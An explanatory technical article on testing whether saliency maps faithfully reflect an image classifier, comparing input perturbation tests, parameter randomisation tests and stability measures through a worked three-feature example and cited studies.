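# Testing whether saliency maps are faithful to a classifier by perturbing its inputs and by perturbing its parameters

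## Saliency maps, faithfulness and the two things a test can change

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of scores, one for each class it can recognise. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters alone why a particular scan was classified as "malignant". A saliency map, which many papers call an attribution, is a common attempt to explain such a result. It gives every feature of the input (for an image, every pixel) a score that is supposed to show how much the feature mattered to one output of the classifier. When these scores are drawn as a heat map over the scan, a red area on top of the tumour looks like an explanation.

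A map can look right, though, and have little to do with what the classifier computed. Researchers test for this in two main ways. They change the input and see how the classifier's output changes, or they change the classifier's parameters and see whether the map changes.

The classifier f has parameters θ, which are the numbers adjusted during training. For an input x and a class c, the classifier produces a class score S(x), usually the raw number the network computes before converting scores into probabilities. A saliency method E takes the classifier, an input and a class and returns a map E(f, x, c) with one number per feature. The class score depends on θ as well as on x, so a map that explains the score should depend on θ too.

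### Seven methods that recur

The gradient is the simplest method. It scores each feature by how fast the class score would change if that feature changed a little:

∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ

Gradient maps tend to be noisy, and they can give no credit to a feature that changes the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input feature, x, that computes S(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. But the function is flat above x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and x gets no credit.

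Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value:

xᵢ · ∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ

If S(x) is a weighted sum of the features, the gradient times the input is exactly what each feature adds to the sum. At the flat spot this product is still zero, because the gradient is zero. And because the picture is a factor in the map, the map may resemble the picture whatever the network has learned.

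Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as the remedy, starts from a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of all features (often a black image). The method averages the gradients along the straight line from b to x:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂S(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The scores then add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness. In the one-feature example, the feature correctly gets a score of 1.

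SmoothGrad runs another saliency method on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and averages the resulting maps. *SmoothGrad* (2017) presents it as a way to sharpen gradient maps, but it also works with other methods.

Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient is calculated. Ordinary backpropagation from the class score to the pixels sets the gradient to zero at every ReLU whose input was negative. Guided Backpropagation also sets it to zero at every ReLU where the backward signal is negative. The resulting maps are clean and sharp, which partly explains their appeal.

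Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts from the class score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed in the forward pass. The shares in each layer add up to the class score, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, so the pixels' shares do too.

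*Grad-CAM* (2016) produces a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer, which represents the image as a stack of small feature maps. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is a blurry patch that shows roughly where the evidence for the class lies.

These methods don't agree with one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. So anyone who uses a saliency map needs a reason to choose one method over another.

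### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness, the criterion that matters here, is the degree to which a saliency map reflects what the classifier computes. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) give a demanding version for images in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, in which a faithful map should mark all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

Plausibility, by contrast, is how convincing the map is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because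 the sensible-looking highlights would tell them when to trust it, but the highlights have nothing to do with the words the model used. So a measured benefit to users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

A faithful map can also look wrong. Suppose a classifier recognises a disease from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of the image. A faithful map highlights that corner. A doctor would call the map bad, even though it correctly shows what a flawed classifier relies on.

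Comparing a saliency map with a hand-drawn outline of the object is an unreliable test of faithfulness. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that such annotations record where the target is, while the evidence a classifier relies on is internal and may lie elsewhere. If the classifier uses the object's surroundings, a faithful map will score badly.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain tumour classifier in the ordinary way, and then again with an extra objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the extra objective, the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases instead of 27%. Of three input perturbation scores, however, one improved, one got worse and one didn't change. These results don't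 support the claim that faithfulness rose. They are also too limited to conclude that it stayed the same, because they come from one dataset and one random seed, and the differences are about the size of the variation between folds of the data. Earlier work had shown that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour, so a map that misses the tumour might still be faithful to the classifier.

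### Why there is no answer key

A saliency map usually can't be graded by comparing it with the correct map, because there isn't one. Jacovi and Goldberg explain that a person who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation wouldn't need it. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct maps as labels.

The correct map can be unclear even for a simple function that we fully understand. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1, but it isn't obvious how much of that increase is due to each feature.

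- Integrated gradients moves both features up together in a straight line. All the way along, x₁ is the smaller one, so only x₁ affects the output. It gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0.
- The Shapley–Shubik method switches the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages. Whichever feature comes first changes nothing, because the other is still 0, and whichever comes second gets all the credit. Each feature ends up with 1/2.

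The two methods disagree even though everything about this function is known and both methods rest on stated principles. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that every method relies on assumptions, for example about what it means for a feature to be absent, and that asking which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed.

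That doesn't make all maps equally good. If the function had a third input that it ignored, a map that gave this input all the credit would be wrong on either view. So it makes sense to look for clear failures, even without an answer key. (Researchers can also build special classifiers whose evidence they know in advance, which gets around part of the problem.)

It is also hard in practice to tell whether an odd-looking map is due to a fault in the method or in the classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical evaluation they could think of distinguished between faults in the method, faults in the model and artefacts of altering the data, so they turned to axioms instead.

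### The edge detector

There is no answer key for saliency maps, and judging them by eye can mislead. The best-known demonstration is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). For three images, the paper compares maps from common saliency methods, applied to the standard image classifier Inception v3, with the output of an edge detector. An edge detector is an image-processing filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, using neither training data nor a classifier. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. The edges also fell on parts of the object that seemed relevant to the class, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an observer who expects an explanation will tend to see one there.

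Adebayo and colleagues also worked out how a real saliency method could behave like an edge detector. Their example is a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are switched on. In a uniform patch of sky, the same pattern of ReLUs repeats at every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes and so does the gradient, which makes the edge show up in the map even if the filter's weights are random. It is less certain that this carries over to deep networks (they say only "perhaps"), but Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that most resembled the edge detector's, and those maps hardly changed when the weights of real networks were randomised.

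The fact that a map picks out the bird is very weak evidence that it is faithful, because a filter that uses no classifier can pick out the bird too. This doesn't prove that an edge-like map is unfaithful, since classifiers may well rely on edges.

The same kind of comparison is useful as a control. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) studied 1,345 mammogram views containing a cancer to see whether saliency maps locate cancers less well in dense breast tissue. They did, before any adjustment for differences between the cases. For Grad-CAM, the ratio of saliency on the lesion to saliency on the rest of the breast was 45% lower in dense breasts. Jaheen also computed a map from the image alone, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy from a lightly blurred one, which leaves small bright spots. On a logarithmic scale, this map showed a gap about half as large as Grad-CAM's. Without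 the control, a reader might have attributed the whole gap to the classifier or the saliency method.

### The two tests, and a third that resembles them

If looking at a saliency map isn't enough to tell whether it is faithful, one has to change something and see what happens. The two obvious things to change are the input and the classifier. The table also includes stability tests, because people often mistake them for one of these two kinds of test.

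| Test | What stays fixed | What the tester alters | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input perturbation test | The trained classifier and the map | Features of the input, in an order or grouping that the tester compares with the map's scores | The change in the class score |
| Model perturbation test | The input | The classifier's parameters | The change in the map |
| Stability test | The trained classifier | The whole input, very slightly | The change in the map |

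In an input perturbation test, the tester typically removes features in order, starting with those the map scores highest. If the map is faithful, the class score should fall quickly. Plotting the score against the amount removed gives a deletion curve, and adding features to an empty image in the same order gives an insertion curve. A pixel can't be taken out of an image, so the tester has to replace it with something else, such as black, the mean colour, a blur or generated content. This is the replacement value, which many papers call the baseline. The altered image may then be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's response to it may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour.

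In a model perturbation test, the tester keeps the image fixed, changes θ, runs the same saliency method again and compares the two maps using a similarity measure such as Spearman rank correlation or the structural similarity index (SSIM). The best-known version is the parameter randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, which replaces learned weights with random ones. The tester can work through the layers from output to input (top-down randomisation) or from input to output (bottom-up). An edge detector fails this test because its output is identical before and after.

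An input perturbation test can evaluate any ranking of pixels, even one drawn by hand, but a model perturbation test needs the saliency method itself, because the tester has to run it again on the altered classifier.

Some applied studies run both kinds of test. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports deletion and insertion curves for 200 test images, alongside a random control, a map of random scores that shows what an uninformative map would obtain. The study then randomises the last parts of the network to rule out that the maps come from something like edge detection. After randomisation, the maps became nearly uniform.

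### Why stability is a different question

A stability test shares one feature with each of the other two. It alters the input, and it watches the map. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define a typical measure, max-sensitivity, as the largest change in the map that any small change to the input can produce:

max ‖E(f, y, c) − E(f, x, c)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

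Here r is a small distance, and a low value means a stable map.

Suppose a saliency method returns the same map for every image, such as a bright disc in the middle. The two terms in the formula are then always equal, so max-sensitivity is zero, the best possible score. But the disc doesn't depend on the classifier, and it would stay the same if you replaced the network with a different one or with random numbers. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) also points out that a constant explanation is stable but lacks fidelity. Akter and colleagues note a less extreme case, in which a map can stay consistent when the image is transformed but highlight a shortcut every time.

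In practice, a method can score well on one of the two properties and badly on the other. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Yeh and colleagues compared several methods on max-sensitivity and on infidelity, a measure that makes large changes to the input and checks whether the map predicts the change in output. The method with the lowest infidelity (0.04, against 0.25 for the plain gradient) was also the least stable, with a max-sensitivity of 1.33, against 1.16. They had designed this method to minimise infidelity, so it was bound to score best on that measure, but nothing in its design forced it to be the least stable.

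Stability is still relevant to faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues also show that if a map is much less stable than the classifier, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. On images of handwritten digits, averaging gradient maps with SmoothGrad reduced both max-sensitivity (from 0.86 to 0.23) and infidelity (from 4.12 to 1.84). Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumption that connects stability to faithfulness, which is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Given this assumption, a map that changes a lot while the output stays the same is evidence against the method, but a stable map is very weak evidence for it, as the constant disc shows. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, found several popular methods unstable, so the test does provide evidence against some methods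 in use.

Even a failed stability test needs careful interpretation, because the classifier itself may be unstable. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, added slight random noise to an image and found that the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and 85% with a little more noise. If the classifier's prediction changes, a faithful map should probably change too, but that change would lower its score on a stability test. Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare maps only between inputs that get nearly the same class score.

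Inconsistent vocabulary makes these tests easy to confuse. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that what one paper calls "robustness" another calls "stability", or even "fidelity". "Sensitivity" is probably the most confusing term. Yeh and colleagues treat it as a fault in a map, Sundararajan and colleagues treat it as an axiom that every good method should satisfy, and Adebayo and colleagues want maps to be sensitive to the parameters. When a paper reports that its maps did well on sensitivity, a reader has to know what the researchers altered and what they measured to interpret the result.

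## What a pass or a failure shows in each test

A classifier with three features is small enough to put through both tests by hand. Let its class score be the weighted sum

f(x) = w·x = 3x₁ + 1x₂ + 0x₃

with weights w = (3, 1, 0), and take the input x = (1, 2, 4). The score is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. To remove a feature, the tester sets it to 0. Removing x₁ lowers the score by 3, removing x₂ lowers it by 2 and removing x₃ changes nothing, in whatever order the tester goes. Because the features don't interact, this classifier does have an answer key, at least for anyone who accepts that 0 means "absent".

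The model perturbation test changes the weights to w′ = (−1, 2, 0.5), which stand in for random numbers. The three features now contribute −1, 4 and 2, which also add up to 5. The altered classifier therefore gives this input the same score as the original, but from different feature contributions.

### Four maps of one classifier

Suppose someone offers four saliency methods for this classifier.

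- Gradient times input multiplies each weight by its feature and gets (3, 2, 0), which is the right answer.
- The raw input method returns the input itself, (1, 2, 4), and never looks at the classifier.
- The misplaced map contains the right contributions, but a bug has written each one against the next feature along. So x₂ gets the 3 that belongs to x₁, x₃ gets the 2 that belongs to x₂, and x₁ gets 0. The map is (0, 3, 2).
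- The template is (3, 2, 1) for every input and every classifier.

The input perturbation test removes features from the highest score to the lowest. Under gradient times input the class score goes from 5 to 2 to 0 to 0. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 (nothing removed) to 1 (everything removed) and straight lines join the points, the area under this deletion curve is

⅓ × [(5 + 2)/2 + (2 + 0)/2 + (0 + 0)/2] = 1.5

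A smaller area is better because it means the score fell early. Three features have six possible orders, whose areas average 2.5, so that is the expected area for a random control. The best possible area is 1.5 and the worst is 3.5.

The model perturbation test recomputes each map with w′ and compares the two versions by Spearman rank correlation. For three features without ties, this is 1 − D/4, where D is the sum of the squared changes in rank. Gradient times input changes from (3, 2, 0) to (−1, 4, 2). The first feature drops two places and the others each rise one, so D = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the correlation is −0.5.

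| Map | Scores with w | Scores with w′ | Class score during deletion | Area (random: 2.5) | Rank correlation | Input test | Model test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (3, 2, 0) | (−1, 4, 2) | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Pass | Pass |
| Raw input | (1, 2, 4) | (1, 2, 4) | 5, 5, 3, 0 | 3.5 | 1 | Fail | Fail |
| Misplaced map | (0, 3, 2) | (2, −1, 4) | 5, 3, 3, 0 | 2.83 | −0.5 | Fail | Pass |
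| Template | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | Pass | Fail |

### Reading the four results

The raw input fails both tests, so neither gives a reason to use it as a saliency map. It ranks the features in the worst possible order, because the largest feature happens to be the one the classifier ignores, and it stays the same when the classifier's parameters change.

The misplaced map depends on every weight and has the same rank correlation as the correct map, yet it gives the most important feature a score of zero. So a map can be sensitive to the parameters without being faithful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of fresh random noise would also pass the model test. Real methods can have the same problem. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan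 and colleagues (2018) removed the pixels that each method scored highest and retrained the network on the altered images. They found that gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than an edge filter, although all three use the trained weights.

Ranking methods by how low their correlations fall would also be a mistake. The correct answers for w and w′ have a correlation of −0.5, so a method that reached −1 would be further from the correct value. Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation had an effect, not to choose between two methods that both pass.

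The template gets the best possible deletion score without using the classifier, because a deletion curve uses only the order of the scores and the template's order happens to be right here. On the altered classifier, the same template gets an area of 3.5, against 2.5 for random order. With thousands of pixels, a fixed map is very unlikely to match the right order by luck, but it can still score well. For example, a bright disc in the middle of the frame will often cover the subject of a photograph. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that an edge detector, which also ignores the classifier, got the best score when they removed the lowest-scored pixels first. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) urges caution about two methods with strong input perturbation scores, because the cosine similarity of their maps stayed close to 1 after randomisation, although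 the ranking of image patches did change.

The template failed the model test even though its map for this input was nearly right. Nobody could have known from the method that the map was nearly right, because it would have given the same map for any other classifier. Adebayo and colleagues state the rule in terms of invariances, which are changes to the data or the classifier that don't affect a method's output. A method is unsuitable for any task that depends on something to which it is invariant. For example, a method that ignores the learned weights can't help anyone debug them. It might still be informative about the network's architecture, so the failure rules it out only for particular uses.

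Gradient times input passes both tests, and in this example we know its map is correct because we know how much each feature contributes. Without that knowledge, the two passes would show only that the map put the features in a useful order and that the method responds to the weights. For example, squaring every score would change neither result, but the map would become (9, 4, 0), which makes x₁ look more than twice as important as x₂ when the true ratio is 1.5.

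### What a good input score agrees with

Gradient times input was certain to do well on the deletion test with this classifier. Setting feature i to 0 lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, which is exactly the value that gradient times input gives for that feature.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that input perturbation tests in general are themselves ways of assigning importance. If a test deletes features and records the change in output, a good score measures how similar the attribution method is to the test's own method. They compared three methods on a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive. The method that works by deleting words scored best when the test deleted words, and the one that works by substituting likely words scored best when the test substituted them. The third method came last in both tests but first in a test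 they designed, which replaced the unimportant words with padding.

In the toy classifier example, changing only the replacement value can make a map with a bug beat the correct one. Suppose the average value of every feature in the data is 1, and the tester uses that as the replacement value. Feature x₁ already equals 1, so replacing it changes nothing, while replacing x₂ lowers the score from 5 to 4. Gradient times input, the correct map, removes x₂ second and gets an area of 4.5, the same as the random average. The misplaced map, which has the bug, removes x₂ first and gets 4.17, the best possible area.

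The 4.17 result is reasonable if "important" means "would change the score if the feature were average". By that definition, x₁ is unimportant for this input, and gradient times input measures something else. The misplaced map still reached its result by accident. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use these tests to compare methods, because nobody can show that one way of altering the input is the faithful one. That seems too strong. A deletion score establishes that the map's ranking agrees with how the output changes under the stated alteration, which is what the user wants to know for some purposes. But as the template shows, it doesn't establish that the method derived the map from the learned computation.

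### Is sensitivity to the parameters really necessary?

Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, call sensitivity to the parameters a necessary condition for faithfulness. They argue that a method whose maps don't change when a layer is randomised isn't using that layer, and so can't depict a decision process that runs through it. This is nearly right, but a faithful map only has to change when the features' contributions change, and parameters can change without affecting those contributions.

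New weights can change the contributions without changing their order. With w′ = (4, 1, 0.1), the contributions would be 4, 2 and 0.4. A faithful map would change, but its rank correlation with the original map would still be 1, and a careless tester would record a failure. If the entries of w′ are independent normal random numbers with mean zero, three features keep their order about 18% of the time. With thousands of pixels, the chance is negligible.

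Different weights can also compute exactly the same function. Suppose the features are never negative, as with pixel brightness, and rewrite the classifier as a small network with two hidden neurons:

f(x) = 1 · ReLU(3x₁) + 1 · ReLU(x₂)

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes two standard ways to change such weights without changing the function. One is to swap the neurons, since the order of a sum doesn't matter. The other is to multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number α and its outgoing weights by 1/α. With α = 10, the first term becomes 0.1 · ReLU(30x₁), which equals the old term for every x₁. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) adds further ways, such as inserting a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. There are still others. *Symmetry in Neural Network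 Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the example of a single neuron ReLU(ax + b), which outputs zero everywhere if (a, b) is (0, 0) or (0, −1), though no swap or rescaling turns one pair into the other.

Gradient times input is still (3, 2, 0) after any of these changes, as it should be. Sundararajan and colleagues make this an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires identical maps for any two networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs. They note that training can end at either set of weights for reasons as trivial as the starting point, and that a map shouldn't depend on that.

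Some methods violate the axiom, so their maps can change even when the function the network computes does not. For example, we can add two neurons to the small network, each computing ReLU(10x₃) with an outgoing weight of zero, and then change those two weights to +1 and −1. The new neurons contribute +40 and −40 at our input, and their contributions cancel at every input. But one version of LRP, the z⁺ rule, passes relevance back only along positive contributions. It now divides the score of 5 in the proportions 3 : 2 : 40, and the map goes from (3, 2, 0) to (0.33, 0.22, 4.44). Almost all the relevance goes to a feature that has no effect on the output. The rank correlation between the two maps is −0.5, the same value with which gradient times input passed. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) carries out a similar construction on a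 real image network, VGG19, and nearly all the attribution moves to parts of the image that have no connection to the output.

This suggests a converse test, in which the tester changes the parameters without changing the function and counts any change in the map as a fault. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a version that shifts every input by a constant and adjusts the first layer's biases to compensate. On the toy classifier, adding 1 to each feature and subtracting 4 from the score leaves the output at 5. The plain gradient is still (3, 1, 0), but gradient times input becomes (6, 3, 0). It is debatable whether this is a fault in the method, because gradient times input treats 0 as absent, and after the shift the value that means "absent" is 1. The test is also very easy to pass, since the template passes it perfectly.

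Jacovi and Goldberg find that some of this work makes a stronger assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This is doubtful in general, because two programs can sort a list by different steps and always return the same result. It is more reasonable for saliency maps, because a map has only one number per input feature and cannot describe internal steps.

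It is less clear what counts as the same function. Suppose x₃ is always twice x₂ in the data, as it is in our input. Then the weights (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0.5) give equal scores on all the data, but gradient times input is (3, 2, 0) for the first and (3, 0, 2) for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom doesn't apply, because the two classifiers differ on inputs where x₃ isn't twice x₂. A deletion test will also distinguish them, but only by setting x₂ to 0 while x₃ stays at 4, which never happens in the data.

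This does not excuse a method whose maps stay the same after full randomisation, because random weights will almost never reproduce a function that took a long training run to find. A tester should still check that the outputs changed, and should check many inputs. The single input used here would not be enough, since w and w′ both give 5 on it. Agreement on the predicted class would be even weaker evidence, because a two-class model that reasons completely at random gives the same prediction half the time, as Ju and colleagues remark.

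### Judging a map and judging a method

An input perturbation test needs only the map, so it can score a single map of a single image. If the template had been (3, 2, 0), its map of this input would have been accurate and identical to the correct one, so no test that uses only the map could have distinguished the two.

The model perturbation test evaluates the method that produced the map. If a method returns the same map for two classifiers whose contributions differ, it must be wrong about at least one of them, but the test doesn't show which. The template, for example, was right about the order of the features under w and wrong under w′. A failure is therefore a reason to distrust the method's maps in general, though a particular map may still be accurate. Sriram and Conati accordingly give each method one sensitivity score per network, averaged over all the layers and 900 images.

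An input test can grade a single map, but the grade may be unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish the fidelity of a method from the fidelity of an individual explanation, and note that someone about to act on one prediction usually cares about the individual explanation. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images. They then measured how consistently the tests ranked the methods from one image to the next, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. They used one network and one dataset, and present the result as a demonstration that such tests can be unreliable. Still, the method with the best average deletion score may not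 have produced the best map for a particular image.

Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness to be judged for single inputs or groups of similar inputs. They expect every method to fail in some cases, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose information. One counterexample is enough to show that a method isn't faithful in every case. A method that is unreliable in general might still be reliable for a certain kind of input, if someone can establish which kind.

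## Running an input perturbation test

The deletion test in the worked example required few choices because the classifier had only three features. A 224 × 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, and the tester has to choose how to group them, how many to remove at a time and what to replace them with. These choices affect the deletion score, so readers need to know them to interpret it.

### The procedure

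1. Choose the features. In text these are usually words or parts of words. In images, testers mostly remove square patches. Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels loses very little information, because the neighbouring pixels still show what was there. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, add that changing only a few pixels can have adversarial effects, where a tiny alteration swings the output.
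2. Rank the patches by the map. The usual way is to add up the map's scores within each patch and sort the totals from highest to lowest. If the map has negative scores, sort by the signed total and not by its size, since removing evidence against the class should raise the class score. Break ties at random. A Grad-CAM map can be zero over much of the image, and a rule such as "left to right" would give those patches an order that the map doesn't contain.
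3. Choose the replacement value. As the three-feature example showed, this choice can change which map wins.
4. Choose the step size. Each step costs one run of the classifier, so small steps are slow, but large steps give a coarse curve on which different methods are hard to tell apart. Some researchers remove as many pixels per step as the image is high, which means 224 steps for a 224-pixel image.
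5. Remove the patches in order and record the class score after each step. Keep following the class that the classifier predicted for the intact image, even after it starts to prefer another one.
6. Reduce the curve to one number, usually an area, and average it over many images.
7. Repeat everything with patches in random order, using the same patches, steps and replacement value. This is the random control.

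Step 5 can use either the raw class score or the probability computed from it. Probabilities are more common, but the probability of "dog" can fall because the altered image looks more like a cat, even if the raw score for "dog" hasn't changed.

### From region perturbation to deletion and insertion

Bach and colleagues had tested LRP by altering the pixels of binary images. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended the idea to colour photographs and made it a general test called region perturbation. They divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, replaced the squares with random values in the order given by the map, and measured how fast the class score fell. LRP did better than gradient maps and an older method called deconvolution on three large collections of photographs.

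In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the deletion and insertion curves in the form that most image papers now use. They wanted a test that didn't compare the map with a person's outline of the object.

They used different replacement values for the two curves. For deletion they filled the removed regions with a constant value, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a heavily blurred copy of the image. On a plain canvas, the outline of the inserted region can itself become evidence: an oval piece of a photograph may look like a balloon. Blurring makes this less likely. (It also gave every method a higher insertion score.)

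Both teams introduced their test alongside their own saliency method, which did well on it. All five researchers who proposed region perturbation had worked on LRP. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed RISE, which covers the image with thousands of random masks, records the class probability for each, and averages the masks weighted by those probabilities. RISE and the deletion test both work by hiding parts of the image, and Ju and colleagues warned about this kind of resemblance between test and method.

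### The areas

Suppose the tester removes everything in m equal steps. Let dₖ be the class score after k steps, so d₀ is the score of the intact image. The area under the deletion curve is

(1/m) · Σ (dₖ₋₁ + dₖ) / 2, summed over k = 1, …, m

A low area is good. Insertion instead uses aₖ, the score after adding the k highest-ranked portions to the empty image, in place of dₖ, so a high area is good.

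Region perturbation uses the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which is the average fall in the score:

AOPC = (1/(m + 1)) · Σ (d₀ − dₖ), summed over k = 0, …, m

A high AOPC is good. If removal continues until nothing is left, every removal order starts and ends at the same scores, so AOPC and the deletion area always rank maps of the same image identically. Some papers leave out the step k = 0, which changes the value but not the ranking.

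The tester can also remove the least relevant features first. The area is computed the same way, but a good map now keeps the score high for longer, so a larger area is better. For the classifier 3x₁ + x₂ with input (1, 2, 4), gradient times input gives an area of 1.5 with the most relevant feature first and 3.5 with the least relevant first. Another common summary is the gap between the two curves, which is 2 here and has an expected value of zero for a random order. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted version of this gap in which early steps count for more.

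Insertion is a separate measurement from least-relevant-first deletion only if the two tests use different replacement values, as they did for Petsiuk and colleagues. If the empty image consists of the same replacement value used in deletion, adding the top 30% of patches produces the same image as removing the bottom 70%. The insertion curve is then the least-relevant-first deletion curve read backwards, and its area is also 3.5 in the example.

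Ordinary deletion and insertion can still disagree about which map is better, because features in a real network interact. For example, either eye may be enough to recognise a face, so removing one changes nothing, although adding one to an empty image changes the score a lot. In a classifier whose features don't interact, removing a group of features lowers the score by as much as adding the group to an empty image raises it. The two areas then add up to a constant (1.5 + 3.5 = 5 in the example), so the same map wins on both.

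*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found such a disagreement on 1,000 photographs. The coarsest version of its saliency method had the best insertion score (0.402, against 0.340 for the finest), and the finest had the best deletion score (0.090, against 0.097 for the coarsest). The paper favors deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a black image unlike any real one. This argument is reasonable for the early part of the deletion curve, but the images in the late part are nearly empty too. The paper's own method also does best on deletion, while RISE does best on insertion.

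### Testing the sizes of the scores

Areas depend only on the order of the map's scores, but two other measures also use the scores' values. In those two measures, eᵢ is the map's score for feature i.

Faithfulness correlation takes many random groups T of n features each. For each group, the tester replaces its features and notes how far the class score falls, then compares this with the sum of the map's scores over the group:

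correlation over T of S(x) − S(x without T) and Σ eᵢ for i in T

A value of 1 means that the falls in the class score rise in a straight line with the sums.

Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, asks for more than a straight line. The tester subtracts a random perturbation I from the input, uses the map to predict how far the class score will fall, and squares the error:

infidelity = average over I of (Σ Iᵢeᵢ − [S(x) − S(x − I)])²

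Zero is the best value. The perturbation can set features to a baseline, a noisy baseline or one of several baselines. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing random squares.

As an example, we can remove one feature at a time from the same classifier's input by setting it to 0. The three perturbations are (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 4), and they lower the class score by 3, 2 and 0. The plain gradient, (3, 1, 0), predicts falls of 3 × 1 = 3, 1 × 2 = 2 and 0 × 4 = 0, so its infidelity is zero. Gradient times input, (3, 2, 0), predicts falls of 3, 2 × 2 = 4 and 0. The second prediction is off by 2, so the infidelity is (0 + 4 + 0)/3 = 1.33.

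This result is odd because the map contains each feature's exact contribution. It arises because gradient times input already multiplies by the feature's value, and the formula does so again. For maps of this kind, Yeh and colleagues leave out the second multiplication, so the prediction is the sum of the removed features' scores. Gradient times input then gets zero and the plain gradient gets 0.33. Yeh and colleagues say that the two kinds of map address different questions and should be compared separately. A paper that puts both kinds into one infidelity table without this correction compares numbers in different units.

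The next table uses the corrected version and changes the correct map in several ways. The faithfulness correlation uses groups of one feature.

| Map | Scores | Deletion area | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (3, 2, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, doubled | (6, 4, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 4.33 |
| The same, plus 10 | (13, 12, 10) | 1.5 | 1 | 100 |
| The same, squared | (9, 4, 0) | 1.5 | 0.97 | 13.33 |
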